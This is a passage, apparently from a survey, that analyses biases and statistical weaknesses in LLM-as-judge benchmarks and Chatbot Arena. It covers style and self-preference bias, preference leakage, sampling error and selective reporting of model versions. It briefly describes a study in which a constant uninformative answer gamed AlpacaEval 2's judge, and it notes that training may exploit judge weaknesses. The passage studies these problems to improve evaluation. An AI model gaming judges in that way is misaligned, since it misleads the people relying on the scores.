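Layout and tone can also affect a verdict. "Auditing the Judge", a preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, tested this by rewriting answers and asking for a new verdict. Recasting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). In separate tests, changing the length reversed 36.6%. The average reversal rate over five features of presentation was 28.6%.

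These figures come from a short report on a minor news site, and a reversal rate is hard to interpret by itself. A judge that is almost undecided may reverse its verdict after any small change, and Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o often reversed its verdict when they swapped the order of the two answers. Rewriting an answer as a "comprehensive" list may also add or lose content. To measure a bias towards lists, we would need to know how many more verdicts moved towards the list than away from it.

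In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues (2024) had judges grade answers on separate criteria, including correctness, safety and style, and give an overall verdict. The overall verdicts followed style more closely than correctness or safety. The judges' preferences also did not correlate with independent measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following in SOS-Bench, a collection of tests.

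The separate grades are weaker evidence about what drives a verdict than they appear, because the same judge supplies both. If a judge forms a general impression of an answer and then gives similar grades on every criterion, the style grade might happen to match the overall verdict most closely even if style had little influence on it. A direct test would insert a factual error into one copy of an answer and worsen the style of another, then compare how much each change lowers the score.

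A second paper by Feuer and colleagues, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), examines this problem on Arena-Hard. It first asks how well a judge's grades on the stated criteria predict its overall verdict. If $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the verdicts that the grades explain, the unexplained share is

$$1 - R^2$$

The unexplained share was above 90% for one judge, the open model DeepSeek-R1-32B. Its verdicts evidently either depended on something other than its own grades or were largely random.

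The paper then examines whether the criteria measure different things. The judges' grades on most of the criteria had correlations above 0.93 with one another. At a correlation of 0.93, one grade accounts for about 86% of the variation in another, so an answer's grade for correctness adds little information to its grade for style. It is therefore difficult to conclude from such grades, as the earlier paper did, that a judge gives style more weight than substance. Some correlation is legitimate, though, because capable models tend to write answers that are both accurate and clear.

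Feuer and colleagues also argue that the way Arena-Hard turns verdicts into a ranking hides this uncertainty. Resampling the verdicts shows how much a score might change with different prompts, but not whether the judge applied the criteria that the benchmark is meant to measure. A score could therefore have a narrow confidence interval even if it's unclear what the score measures.

The result for DeepSeek-R1-32B may not hold for Arena-Hard's standard judges. An overall verdict can also be sensible even if the judge can't break it down into consistent grades, just as people often know which of two letters reads better without being able to score each one for tone and structure. But a paper that attributes an Arena-Hard gain to more accurate or more complete answers needs evidence beyond the overall verdicts.

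Arena-Hard's style control does not adjust for tone, so a method that teaches a model to sound more confident or more polite could still raise the model's score. Researchers can test whether a suspected feature explains one method's lead over another by having another model remove the feature from both methods' answers, checking that the content is unchanged, and judging the answers again. If the lead disappears, the feature probably produced it.

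### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. It is hard to measure, since a strong model may favour its own answers simply because they are better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They considered their data too limited to establish a bias.

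Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own answers because they recognise them. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from text by people and other models more often than chance. They then fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised their own text, and found that a model's preference for its own answers rose roughly linearly with this ability. This is stronger evidence that recognition causes the preference than a correlation among existing models would be, although fine-tuning can change other behaviour too.

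A judge might also favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor imagines asking one model a subjective multiple-choice question and having a second model assess the answer. If the second is a copy of the first, it will probably reach the same answer and mark it correct. Hiding the author's name or rewording the answer would not remove this bias, because the judge would still agree with the content.

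#### How much self-preference is deserved

Chen, Wei and colleagues avoided the problem of subjective quality by using questions with checkable answers: competition mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs. Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters judged their own answers against those of seven other models. The main measures used only questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct.

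In these experiments, models that solved more problems were also better judges. The correlation between a model's accuracy at the task and its accuracy as a judge was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for knowledge and 0.90 for programming. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but mostly because those answers were right. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer to a mathematics question, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time.

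When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5 72B still preferred its own 86% of the time on the mathematics questions and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions.

The 96.6% and the 86% are compatible because they are calculated over different sets of questions. Suppose that exactly one answer is right on each of 100 questions, and that the judge's own answer is right on 95 of them. If the judge chooses its own answer on 90 of those 95 and on four of the other five, then 90 of the 94 times it chooses its own answer, or 96%, it is correct, even though it also chose 80% of its own wrong answers.

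Even the 86% may overstate the bias. The judge is probably weak on the questions it got wrong, so it may fail to recognise the right answer whichever model wrote the wrong one. A fairer comparison would show the judge the same mistake in another model's answer. If it accepted that answer 80% of the time, only 6 of the 86 points would reflect a preference for its own answers.

Reasoning at length before the verdict made the judge less likely to favour its own wrong answers. Arena-Hard includes a similar step, in which the judge first writes its own solution. This may help when the judge can solve the problem, but if its solution is wrong, it may favour an answer with the same mistake.

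#### Separating bias from quality

Most requests in AlpacaEval have no single correct answer, so researchers need another way to hold quality constant. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings. Its statistical model estimates whether a judge scores its own answers higher than other models' answers that people rated equally good. The model also adjusts for some judges being more generous than others. Of the nine judges tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments that stand in for their true quality.

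In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs of answers of equal quality, so that any consistent preference for the judge's own answer would count as bias. They tested 20 models and found that stronger models often showed more bias. They reduced the bias by having the judge score separate dimensions of an answer. This depends on the judge's ability to tell the dimensions apart, which Feuer and colleagues' results cast doubt on for some judges.

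Without such controls, comparisons can be badly misleading. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports the average score that each of ten judges gave to its own answers and to other models' answers. Five of the raw gaps were statistically significant:

| Judge | Own answers | Others' answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
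| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | -0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.75 | 4.65 | -0.90 |

Three of the ten judges seemed to favour their own answers and two seemed to underrate theirs, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for confounders. Two of the ten were also poorly suited to any such test, because at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores.

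Other recent results conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a November 2026 paper on medical questions, eight models ranked eight answers, including their own. The paper reports that every judge favoured itself, placing its own answer an average of 1.22 positions closer to first than the other judges did. Even judges whose answers ranked among the weakest did this. Because the paper compares each judge only with the other judges, it doesn't show how much a doctor would disagree with them.

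*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no self-preference in a dataset where three models answered the same questions in several languages. The analysis took each judge's relative preference for an answer, then subtracted the preference that human raters showed and any remaining preference that judges from other model families shared. The remainder ranged from -0.035 to +0.028 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) likewise found little or no effect when four models revised text to meet objectively checkable requirements.

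The size of self-preference therefore seems to depend on the judge, the task and how quality is measured. It is probably smaller when the instructions leave the judge little room for subjective judgment, but these studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

In September 2026, Arena summarised its study *Self-Preference of AI Judges* by saying that judges "prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do". Taken literally, this means that a model acting as judge chooses its own answer 1.7 times as often as people choose it. If people chose a model's answer in 30% of comparisons, the model would choose it in 51%. The figure doesn't mean that judges choose their own answers 70% of the time or that their win rates rise by 70 percentage points.

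The ratio uses human votes as the standard of quality, so it includes both bias and any legitimate disagreement between judges and voters. If a judge noticed a factual error in the other answer that voters had missed, its verdict would add to the 70%. Chen, Wei and colleagues' results suggest that such cases could be common for strong models on questions with right answers.

#### What self-preference does to a comparison of methods

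In AlpacaEval 2's standard set-up, the GPT-4 Turbo preview judges other models' answers against its own, so any self-preference lowers every other model's score. Arena-Hard 0.1 has a milder version of this problem, because its GPT-4 Turbo judge compares models' answers with those of an earlier GPT-4.

Suppose two methods would score 30% and 34% with a fair judge, but the actual judge multiplies the baseline's odds of winning by 1.5. The scores fall to 22.2% and 25.6%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.3, but the better method still leads. Now suppose the second method also makes its model write more like the judge, which lowers the multiplier to 1.22 for that model. Its score rises to 29.7% and its lead more than doubles to 7.5 points, although its answers are no better than before.

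The second case is the worrying one, and training on preferences from the judge's own model family could produce it. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk, but researchers would still need to check where their training data came from, since a method can train a model to imitate another model that the researchers never used directly.

### What a panel of judges can correct

Another common correction is to average the verdicts of several judges. If judge $j$ has a bias $b_j$ towards some feature, a panel of $k$ judges has the average bias

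$$\bar{b} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j$$

A panel of judges reduces biases that differ between the judges but not biases they share. If three judges from different developers each add 6 points to their own family's answers, a panel that averages their scores adds only 2 points to each family's answers. Excluding each judge from comparisons that involve its own family would remove those 2 points as well. But if all three judges add 6 points for longer answers, so does the panel.

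Agreement within the panel can also give false confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, argues that developers wrongly treat agreement among judges, or among repeated answers from one model, as a sign of correctness. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* makes a similar point in its subtitle, "Why Inter-LLM Consensus Is Not Human Alignment". Models trained on similar text and preference data may well share tastes that people lack. In some cases, Han and Kim's judges agreed with each other against the voter far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, though careless votes may explain part of that.

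Using a panel of judges may also make scores look more precise. Li and colleagues slightly raised Arena-Hard's separability by combining two judges. A panel is useful if the judges' errors differ, but if the judges share a preference for a style that one method has learned, the panel will separate the methods more clearly because of style rather than quality.

### Answers that exploit the judge

Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested an extreme case in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024). They gave the same uninformative answer to every AlpacaEval 2 prompt and reported a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, with the GPT-4 Turbo preview as judge. Arena-Hard 2.0's judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, were released after the experiment, so the figure doesn't measure how vulnerable they are.

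Ordinary preference training is very unlikely to produce such answers, and anyone who read a few of them would notice. Smaller exploits are harder to notice because the answers still look reasonable. Researchers can also introduce them without intending to cheat, through how they choose which version of a model to report.

Suppose a team trains ten equally good versions of a model with different settings and reports the one with the highest AlpacaEval 2 score. If the judge's bias towards each version varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, bias will give the chosen version an expected advantage of about 2.3 points. The advantage would persist on new prompts because the judge would still overrate that version's habits. If the team tuned the competing method less thoroughly, most of the 2.3 points would appear as a lead for its own method. Choosing the settings with one judge and reporting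 results from another would reduce the advantage to the extent that the judges' biases differ.

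## What happens to human votes when training raises an automatic score

A language model judge with known biases could still be useful if people also preferred the models that it scored highly. The most direct test is to compare how much preference training changes a model's automatic scores and its Arena score. Few such comparisons exist, because researchers mostly train small models that never enter Chatbot Arena. In two well-documented before-and-after pairs with both kinds of score, voters preferred the trained version, but by a much smaller margin than in the judge's scores.

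### Two models before and after preference training

Meng, Xia and Chen's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* describes a SimPO run that started from Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model. The training data were answers to UltraFeedback prompts, with preferences from ArmoRM, an open reward model.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 70B from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. According to the model card, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct-HF*, NVIDIA used REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A reward model supplied the rewards, and people had labelled the preference data.

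Both pairs isolate preference training unusually well. Each trained model began as a finished chat model, neither developer mentions any other training step, and the public can download all four models. Meta's 2025 entry of Llama 4 Maverick was much less transparent. The platform's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. They then added the public version.

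| Measure | Gemma 2 9B | With SimPO | Llama 3.1 70B | Nemotron 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 44.9% | 72.4% | 38.1% | 57.6% |
| Arena-Hard 0.1 | 40.8% | 59.1% | 55.7% | 85.0% |
| Arena score, March 2025, without style control | 1192 | 1216 | 1248 | 1268 |
| Arena score, December 2025, probably with style control | 1264 | 1278 | 1293 | 1297 |

NVIDIA published all the automatic scores for its pair of models. For Gemma, Liu and colleagues measured the starting model's AlpacaEval 2 score and Meng and colleagues measured the trained model's, so the gain is only approximate. Gemma's Arena-Hard scores come from *Textual understanding on Arena-Hard*, a listing by the aggregator Wizwand.

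The March votes come from a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face. The December votes come from a copy of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) that omits the models' names, but the developers, licences and vote counts identify all four. The copy doesn't state whether style control was on, but it was the default by then, and the order of the models is consistent with it. The scale moved between the two dates, so only the gaps within a row are meaningful.

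LMArena also changed its vote filters and weights during 2025, so style control may not explain the whole difference between the two rows. In April 2026, Arena released its complete leaderboard history with and without style control, which would let researchers repeat this comparison using scores from a single date.

### How much of the gain the voters shared

Percentage points on a benchmark and points on the Arena scale measure different things, but the Bradley-Terry model gives a rough conversion. Suppose that a model's win rate against a fixed baseline was $p_0$ before training and $p_1$ after it. If the judge's verdicts were votes, training would have raised the Arena score by

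$$400 \log_{10}\left(\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}\right)$$

For Nemotron on AlpacaEval 2, the odds of beating the baseline rose from 0.616 to 1.358, a factor of 2.2. This equals 138 points, so Nemotron should win 69% of its battles against the model it started from. The table applies the same calculation to the other scores. The ranges for the votes are approximate 95% intervals, calculated as if the two models' errors were independent.

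| Evidence | SimPO: gain in points | SimPO: win share against starting model | Nemotron: gain in points | Nemotron: win share against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 203 | 76% | 138 | 69% |
| Arena-Hard | 129 | 68% | 262 | 82% |
| Votes, March 2025 | 24 ± 6 | 53.4% | 20 ± 7 | 52.9% |
| Votes, December 2025 | 14 ± 8 | 52.0% | 4 ± 9 | 50.6% |

As the automatic scores predicted, both trained models did clearly better with voters than their starting models when style was not controlled for. But the gains were only about a seventh as large as AlpacaEval 2 implied for Nemotron, and about an eighth as large for SimPO. In the December scores, only SimPO's gain is still distinguishable from zero.

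Part of the shortfall comes from Arena-Hard's scoring, which counts "much better" verdicts three times and so raises the scores of models that win by wide margins. Nemotron averages 0.715 in Stanford AIMS Lab's dataset, which gives partial credit for narrow wins, but its official score is 85.0%. The 262 points are therefore probably too many, and AlpacaEval 2 offers a fairer comparison because it has no such weights.

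Ties also narrow the gaps between Arena scores. If visitors had called a third of the battles a tie and otherwise agreed with AlpacaEval 2's judge, Nemotron's lead would have shrunk from 138 points to about 89, still more than four times its lead in March.

Careless voting would have the same effect as ties, but about 85% of votes would have to be random to turn a 69% win share into 52.9%. Voters that careless could not have agreed with Berkeley's expert raters as often as Chiang and colleagues found.

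Selection probably explains some of the rest. Both models attracted attention because their automatic scores were unusually high, and such scores tend to include some luck and some of the judge's bias. A more ordinary model might lose less of its gain when people vote on it, but two pairs are too few to estimate this.

### What tuning bought compared with size

Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B is a useful comparison because it improves on the same 70B model in a different way. Its December figure is a range because the leaderboard lists the model at two numerical precisions.

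| Change from Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Votes, March 2025 | Votes, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's preference training | +19.5 | +29.3 | +20 | +4 |
| Nearly six times as many parameters | +1.2 | +13.6 | +20 | +40 to +42 |

Preference training appears to have raised AlpacaEval 2 scores enormously, while greater model size seems to have made almost no difference. In human votes scored without style control, the two changes produced equal gains, and in the December scores the larger model led by a wide margin. A researcher who had only the automatic scores would have chosen Nemotron over the 405B model with great confidence.

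NVIDIA did choose on that basis at first. Its model card describes the automatic scores as "known to be predictive" of the Arena score. It also reports that on 1 October 2024 Nemotron led AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 24 October the model had entered Chatbot Arena, where it ranked 9th, or 26th with style control.

Voters may have preferred Nemotron to its starting model because its answers were longer. On MT-Bench they averaged 2,200 characters, 27% more than the starting model's 1,729. The March ranking supports this explanation, and using a single date avoids the changes in method between March and December. Nemotron ranked 21 places above its starting model without style control and five places above it with style control. The SimPO model's lead over Gemma fell only from 16 places to 14. Style therefore seems to explain most of Nemotron's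 lead but little of the SimPO model's.

The 19.5-point gain is already length-controlled, however, so length alone can't explain why AlpacaEval 2's judge overrated Nemotron. The judge may have responded to the answers' formatting, which the length correction doesn't adjust for, or to something in their tone.

To its credit, NVIDIA stated its expectations in advance. In the Hugging Face discussion *Metrics compared to 3.1-70b Instruct by Meta*, an NVIDIA representative wrote that the model should be no better at mathematics or coding than the one it started from. The company expected people to prefer the new model's answers and was testing this in Chatbot Arena.

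The coding votes fit that forecast. On Arena's coding leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Nemotron ranks 303rd and its starting model 297th. The SimPO model ranks 341st, one place above the original Gemma. Gaps this small may well be noise, but neither model improved nearly as much on the coding leaderboard as on Arena-Hard, whose prompts are mostly technical.

Nexusflow's Athene-70B and Athene-V2-Chat also appear to be tuned versions of other models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They led those models by 44 and 18 points in March 2025, but the leads again shrank by December, to 29 and 11. If Athene was tuned from those models, preference training can gain more votes than it did for Nemotron.

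### Training on data from Chatbot Arena

An experiment can show more than these cases because the researcher decides what changes between two versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Their abstract describes this as a relative gain of up to 112% (26.4 points divided by 23.5).

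The difference is about nine standard errors, so a lucky choice of prompts can't explain it. Singh and colleagues conclude that access to the platform's data gives some developers an advantage and encourages overfitting to the Arena at the expense of general quality.

LMArena, which runs the platform, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge and no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would raise an Arena score by 112%, or by any particular amount.

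The objection is sound, and the Nemotron case supports it. Singh and colleagues' gain corresponds to about 204 Arena points if voters agreed with the judge. Nemotron's gain on Arena-Hard was even larger in these terms, and its March votes rose by only 20 points. (Both sides have an interest in the question. Several of the paper's contributors work at Cohere, which enters models in Chatbot Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product.)

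The experiment shows how a training set can favour a benchmark. Arena-Hard's prompts came from Chatbot Arena, so a model trained on Arena conversations has been trained on the kinds of request that Arena-Hard tests. If those requests are typical of what people ask, this training is useful rather than a form of cheating, and the higher score partly reflects a better assistant.

The rise on Arena-Hard could equally come from a model that improved at everything, so to establish overfitting we would need to see the gain disappear on tests that use other prompts. What the Arena data replaced also matters, because a 70% share leaves only 30% of the mixture for everything else.

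Later work by the platform suggests that training on its votes can win a model more votes, at least for images. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on five million votes and that the model then reached second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The training also used rewards from explicit rubrics, so the votes may not explain all of the gain. The result also may not carry over to text, which, unlike an image, can make factual claims that voters overlook.

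### When a relative of the judge labels the training data

A benchmark's judge can also favour a model because of the data it was trained on. In *Preference Leakage*, Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) use the title term for a judge's bias towards models that learned from the judge or a related model. They consider cases where the judge and the model that generated the training data are the same, where one descends from the other, and where both belong to the same family.

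In an experiment to measure the bias, GPT-4o, a Gemini model and a Llama model each wrote a set of training answers, and small student models were fine-tuned on each set. The three large models then judged the students on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The judges tended to favour the students trained on their own answers.

It is essential to this design that every judge sees every student, since one judge's preference for its own student could simply mean that the student is better. Suppose that judge A prefers student A to student B by 10 points, while judge B prefers student B by 6. If both judges are equally biased, with $q$ for student A's true lead and $l$ for the leakage, then

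$$q + l = 10, \qquad q - l = -6$$

The true lead is 2 points and the leakage is 8. A paper using only judge A would have reported a lead five times the true one, and a paper using only judge B would have reported the wrong winner.

This is harder to notice than self-preference. In an alignment paper, the only answers of its own that the judge grades are the baseline's, and the trained model may come from another developer. The judge is connected to the model through the training data, for example when researchers train on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings and a later GPT-4 judges the result.

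When two methods train on the same data, some of the leakage cancels in a comparison between them, though a method that fits the preferences more closely will pick up more of the labeller's tastes. The leakage doesn't cancel in a comparison between a trained model and its starting model, because only the trained model was trained on that data.

Most of the student models in Dawei Li and colleagues' experiments learned by imitating whole answers. DPO and SimPO usually learn from rankings of answers, which copies style less directly, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

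Training on human labels doesn't by itself keep automatic scores in line with human votes. People labelled the preference data that NVIDIA used, yet Nemotron's gain was still seven times as large in the judge's scores as in the votes. The preferences of paid annotators, Chatbot Arena's visitors and GPT-4 Turbo evidently differ, or else reinforcement learning trained Nemotron to exploit weaknesses that the reward model and the judge had in common.

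If a method's lead shrinks under a judge from a developer that had no part in labelling the data, leakage is a likely cause.

### How much of a small gain could be chance

The automatic scores rose by 18 to 29 points in the two pairs of models. Typical method papers report gains of only two or three points, and sampling error becomes the main concern for gains that small.

At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and 2.2 on Arena-Hard's 500. It can be lower on AlpacaEval 2 because the judge gives probabilities. NVIDIA lists standard errors from 0.90 to 1.65 points for five models. Even the smallest of these is larger than the 0.1-point lead behind Nemotron's claim to first place on AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 57.6% and GPT-4o scored 57.5%.

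The gap between two methods' scores is less certain than either score because it includes the errors in both. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.2 on Arena-Hard. A two-point gain would then be smaller than one standard error on either benchmark.

The errors aren't independent, however, because both methods answer the same prompts. If a set happens to contain many prompts on which the baseline is weak, both scores rise together and the gap stays about the same. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the results on single prompts, $n$ for the number of prompts and $r$ for the correlation between the two methods' results, the standard error of the gap is

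$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}}$$

At a 50% win rate, $\sigma$ is 50 points if every verdict is a win or a loss.

| Correlation between the methods' results | Standard error of the gap, AlpacaEval 2 | Standard error of the gap, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

A two-point gain is significant at the 95% level only if the correlation is at least 0.83 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.90 on Arena-Hard. Two versions of one model might be that similar if the training changed little, but such training is unlikely to be much of an advance.

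A two-point lead on Arena-Hard is a lead of ten prompts out of 500. If two methods get the same verdict on 400 prompts, and the new method wins 55 of the other 100 while the old one wins 45, the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{100} = 10$ prompts, so the ten-prompt lead could easily be due to chance. If the methods differ on only 20 prompts and the new one wins 15, the standard error is about 4.5 prompts, and the same lead is more than two standard errors.

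This calculation requires the results for each prompt, but no new answers or verdicts. Readers can't do it with only two win rates and their separate intervals, so papers should publish the verdict on every prompt, or at least an interval for the gap between the win rates.

### Random seeds and decoding

Pairing by prompt measures how much the gap would change with other prompts, but it treats the two trained models as fixed. A claim about a training method also has to hold for other models the method could have produced.

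Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, which researchers set with a number called a random seed. If scores from repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of $s$, and a team trains $k$ models with each method, the standard error of the gap becomes

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{prompts}}^2 + \frac{2s^2}{k}}$$

If $s$ is 1 point and the error from the prompts is 1.1 points, the most favourable AlpacaEval 2 figure above, the standard error with one run of each method is 1.8 points. A two-point gain that looked promising is then again hard to distinguish from noise. The standard error falls to 1.4 points with three runs each and to 1.3 with five. Further runs help less and less because they don't reduce the error from the prompts.

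Scores also vary because a model that picks its words at random writes different answers each time. Settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, can favour one method over another. NVIDIA's 29-point gain is larger than the 11-point discrepancy between two published Arena-Hard scores for Llama 3.1 70B, but most gains in method papers are smaller than that discrepancy.

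### Tuning the competing method

Extra runs can't correct for unequal tuning. DPO and SimPO depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate and $\beta$, and a team usually knows its own method best. Suppose a method's true score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the team tries 30 settings for its own method and three for the competitor, and reports the best of each, its own method will lead by 1.8 points on average even if the two are equally good, which is almost as much as a typical two-point gain. Unequal tuning probably also explains part of why the three groups that trained SimPO on the base version of Llama 3 8B disagree about its lead.

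Some comparisons don't involve any retuning. Wizwand lists Arena-Hard results for Uni-DPO, a 2025 variant of DPO, beside those of its competitors. The scores for the instruct version of Llama 3 8B, 32.6% for DPO and 33.8% for SimPO, are identical to those Meng and colleagues published in 2024, which suggests that somebody copied them.

The listing also has a revised SimPO recipe, version 0.2, which scores 36.5%. Uni-DPO scores 37.3% with its original recipe and 40.6% with its own version 0.2. It therefore leads SimPO by 3.5 points when both use their original recipes and by 4.1 when both use their revised ones. Mixing versions would change the lead to 6.8 points for revised Uni-DPO against original SimPO, or to only 0.8 for original Uni-DPO against revised SimPO.

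A fair test would give every method the same starting model, data and number of tuning attempts. The team would choose the settings on separate prompts, then train several models with them and score all the models in one session. This takes more work than copying a competitor's score, but models with 8 billion parameters are small enough for many groups to do it.

### Checking a two-point gain with people

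A team that asks people directly, instead of relying on these statistics, needs many votes to detect a small gain. Suppose a new method raises a length-controlled win rate from 40% to 42%. If people agreed with the judge, the new model would lead the old one by about 14 Arena points and win 52.1% of their battles. Distinguishing that rate from 50% would take a little over 2,000 votes.

If human votes reflected only a seventh of the gain, as they did for Nemotron before style control, the new model would win 50.3% of its battles. Confirming a lead that small would take about 110,000 votes, more than 14 times as many as Nemotron had received by March 2025. A human study with a few hundred votes would almost certainly find no clear winner in either case, so it could not support or refute the automatic score.

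## Observational studies of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Developers choose which versions of a model to enter in Chatbot Arena, and LMArena, which runs the platform, decides how often each model appears and when to retire it. Outside researchers can't experiment on those decisions, so they look for the effects in the leaderboard's records and in samples of live battles. The most extensive such study is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025), to which LMArena replied claim by claim.

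### Private testing before a release

Singh and colleagues assembled records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Unreleased models appear on the site under anonymous labels. To find out who developed them, the team collected 5,800 live battles between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity.

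Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on the platform's leaderboard for image understanding. The start-up Reka had one private version, and academic laboratories had none. Models' answers about who developed them are sometimes wrong, so the counts may not be exact, but Singh and colleagues consider them conservative.

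"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes the private testing of multiple model versions before release as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena answered that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It also said it had helped Cohere, where several of the study's contributors work, test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Still, even a rule open to everyone gives the most help to companies that have many versions to test and know they can test them.

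Neither side disputes that a developer could test many versions and publish the score of only one.

### How choosing the best version raises a score

Suppose that a developer tests $N$ equally good versions and that each score has a standard error of $e$ points. The highest of the $N$ scores will on average be too high by $c_N e$, where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Chatbot Arena scores have a standard error of about 10 points after 1,200 votes, which gives these figures:

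| Versions tested | Expected excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A developer who tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score can expect that score to be 15 points too high, without having improved the model. An error of that size hardly affects a ranking that spans hundreds of points, but it could reverse the order of two models with similar scores, and those are the comparisons that matter in alignment papers.

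The excess shrinks if the chosen version keeps collecting votes. If it gets another 3,600 votes after its release and the platform pools them with the first 1,200, the expected excess falls from 15 points to about 4. If the platform discards the early votes, the expected excess disappears. LMArena relies on this argument when it says that selection bias "quickly goes to zero". Its simulation put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives about 14, so LMArena's estimate is plausible.

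Singh and colleagues' simulation produced a much larger effect, about 50 points for 20 versions. (A summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten.) LMArena's technical objection, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the result depends entirely on how much the simulation assumes the versions vary. A 50-point gain from 20 versions requires the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per version, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so most of the variation would have to come from real differences between the versions.

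LMArena sees no harm in those real differences between versions, because a benchmark is supposed to help a developer find its best model. If the true Arena scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each is measured with a standard error of 10, the version with the highest measured score will on average be measured at 34 points above the mean of the ten. About 27 of those points are real and 7 are luck.

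But a "real" lead here means only that the version wins more votes. If it wins them through tone or formatting, the lead will persist in fresh votes, since new voters presumably have much the same tastes as earlier ones. Waiting for fresh votes removes the luck, but a competitor with equally good training who enters only one version still unfairly misses out on the 27 points.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, and it is right that the gap doesn't prove a difference in quality. Each interval extends about 21 points either side of the score, so two copies of one model should differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The experiment shows that a developer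 allowed to publish only the better score gains from this noise. The gap is also larger than the 14-point lead the SimPO-trained Gemma had over its starting model in December 2025, although that comparison rested on many more votes.

The team then entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. This gap is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

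### Who receives the data

Every battle also gives developers data they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the platform's data and OpenAI 20.4%, based on the number of battles each company's models played. By contrast, 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%, and another 41 models that are fully open source received 8.9%.

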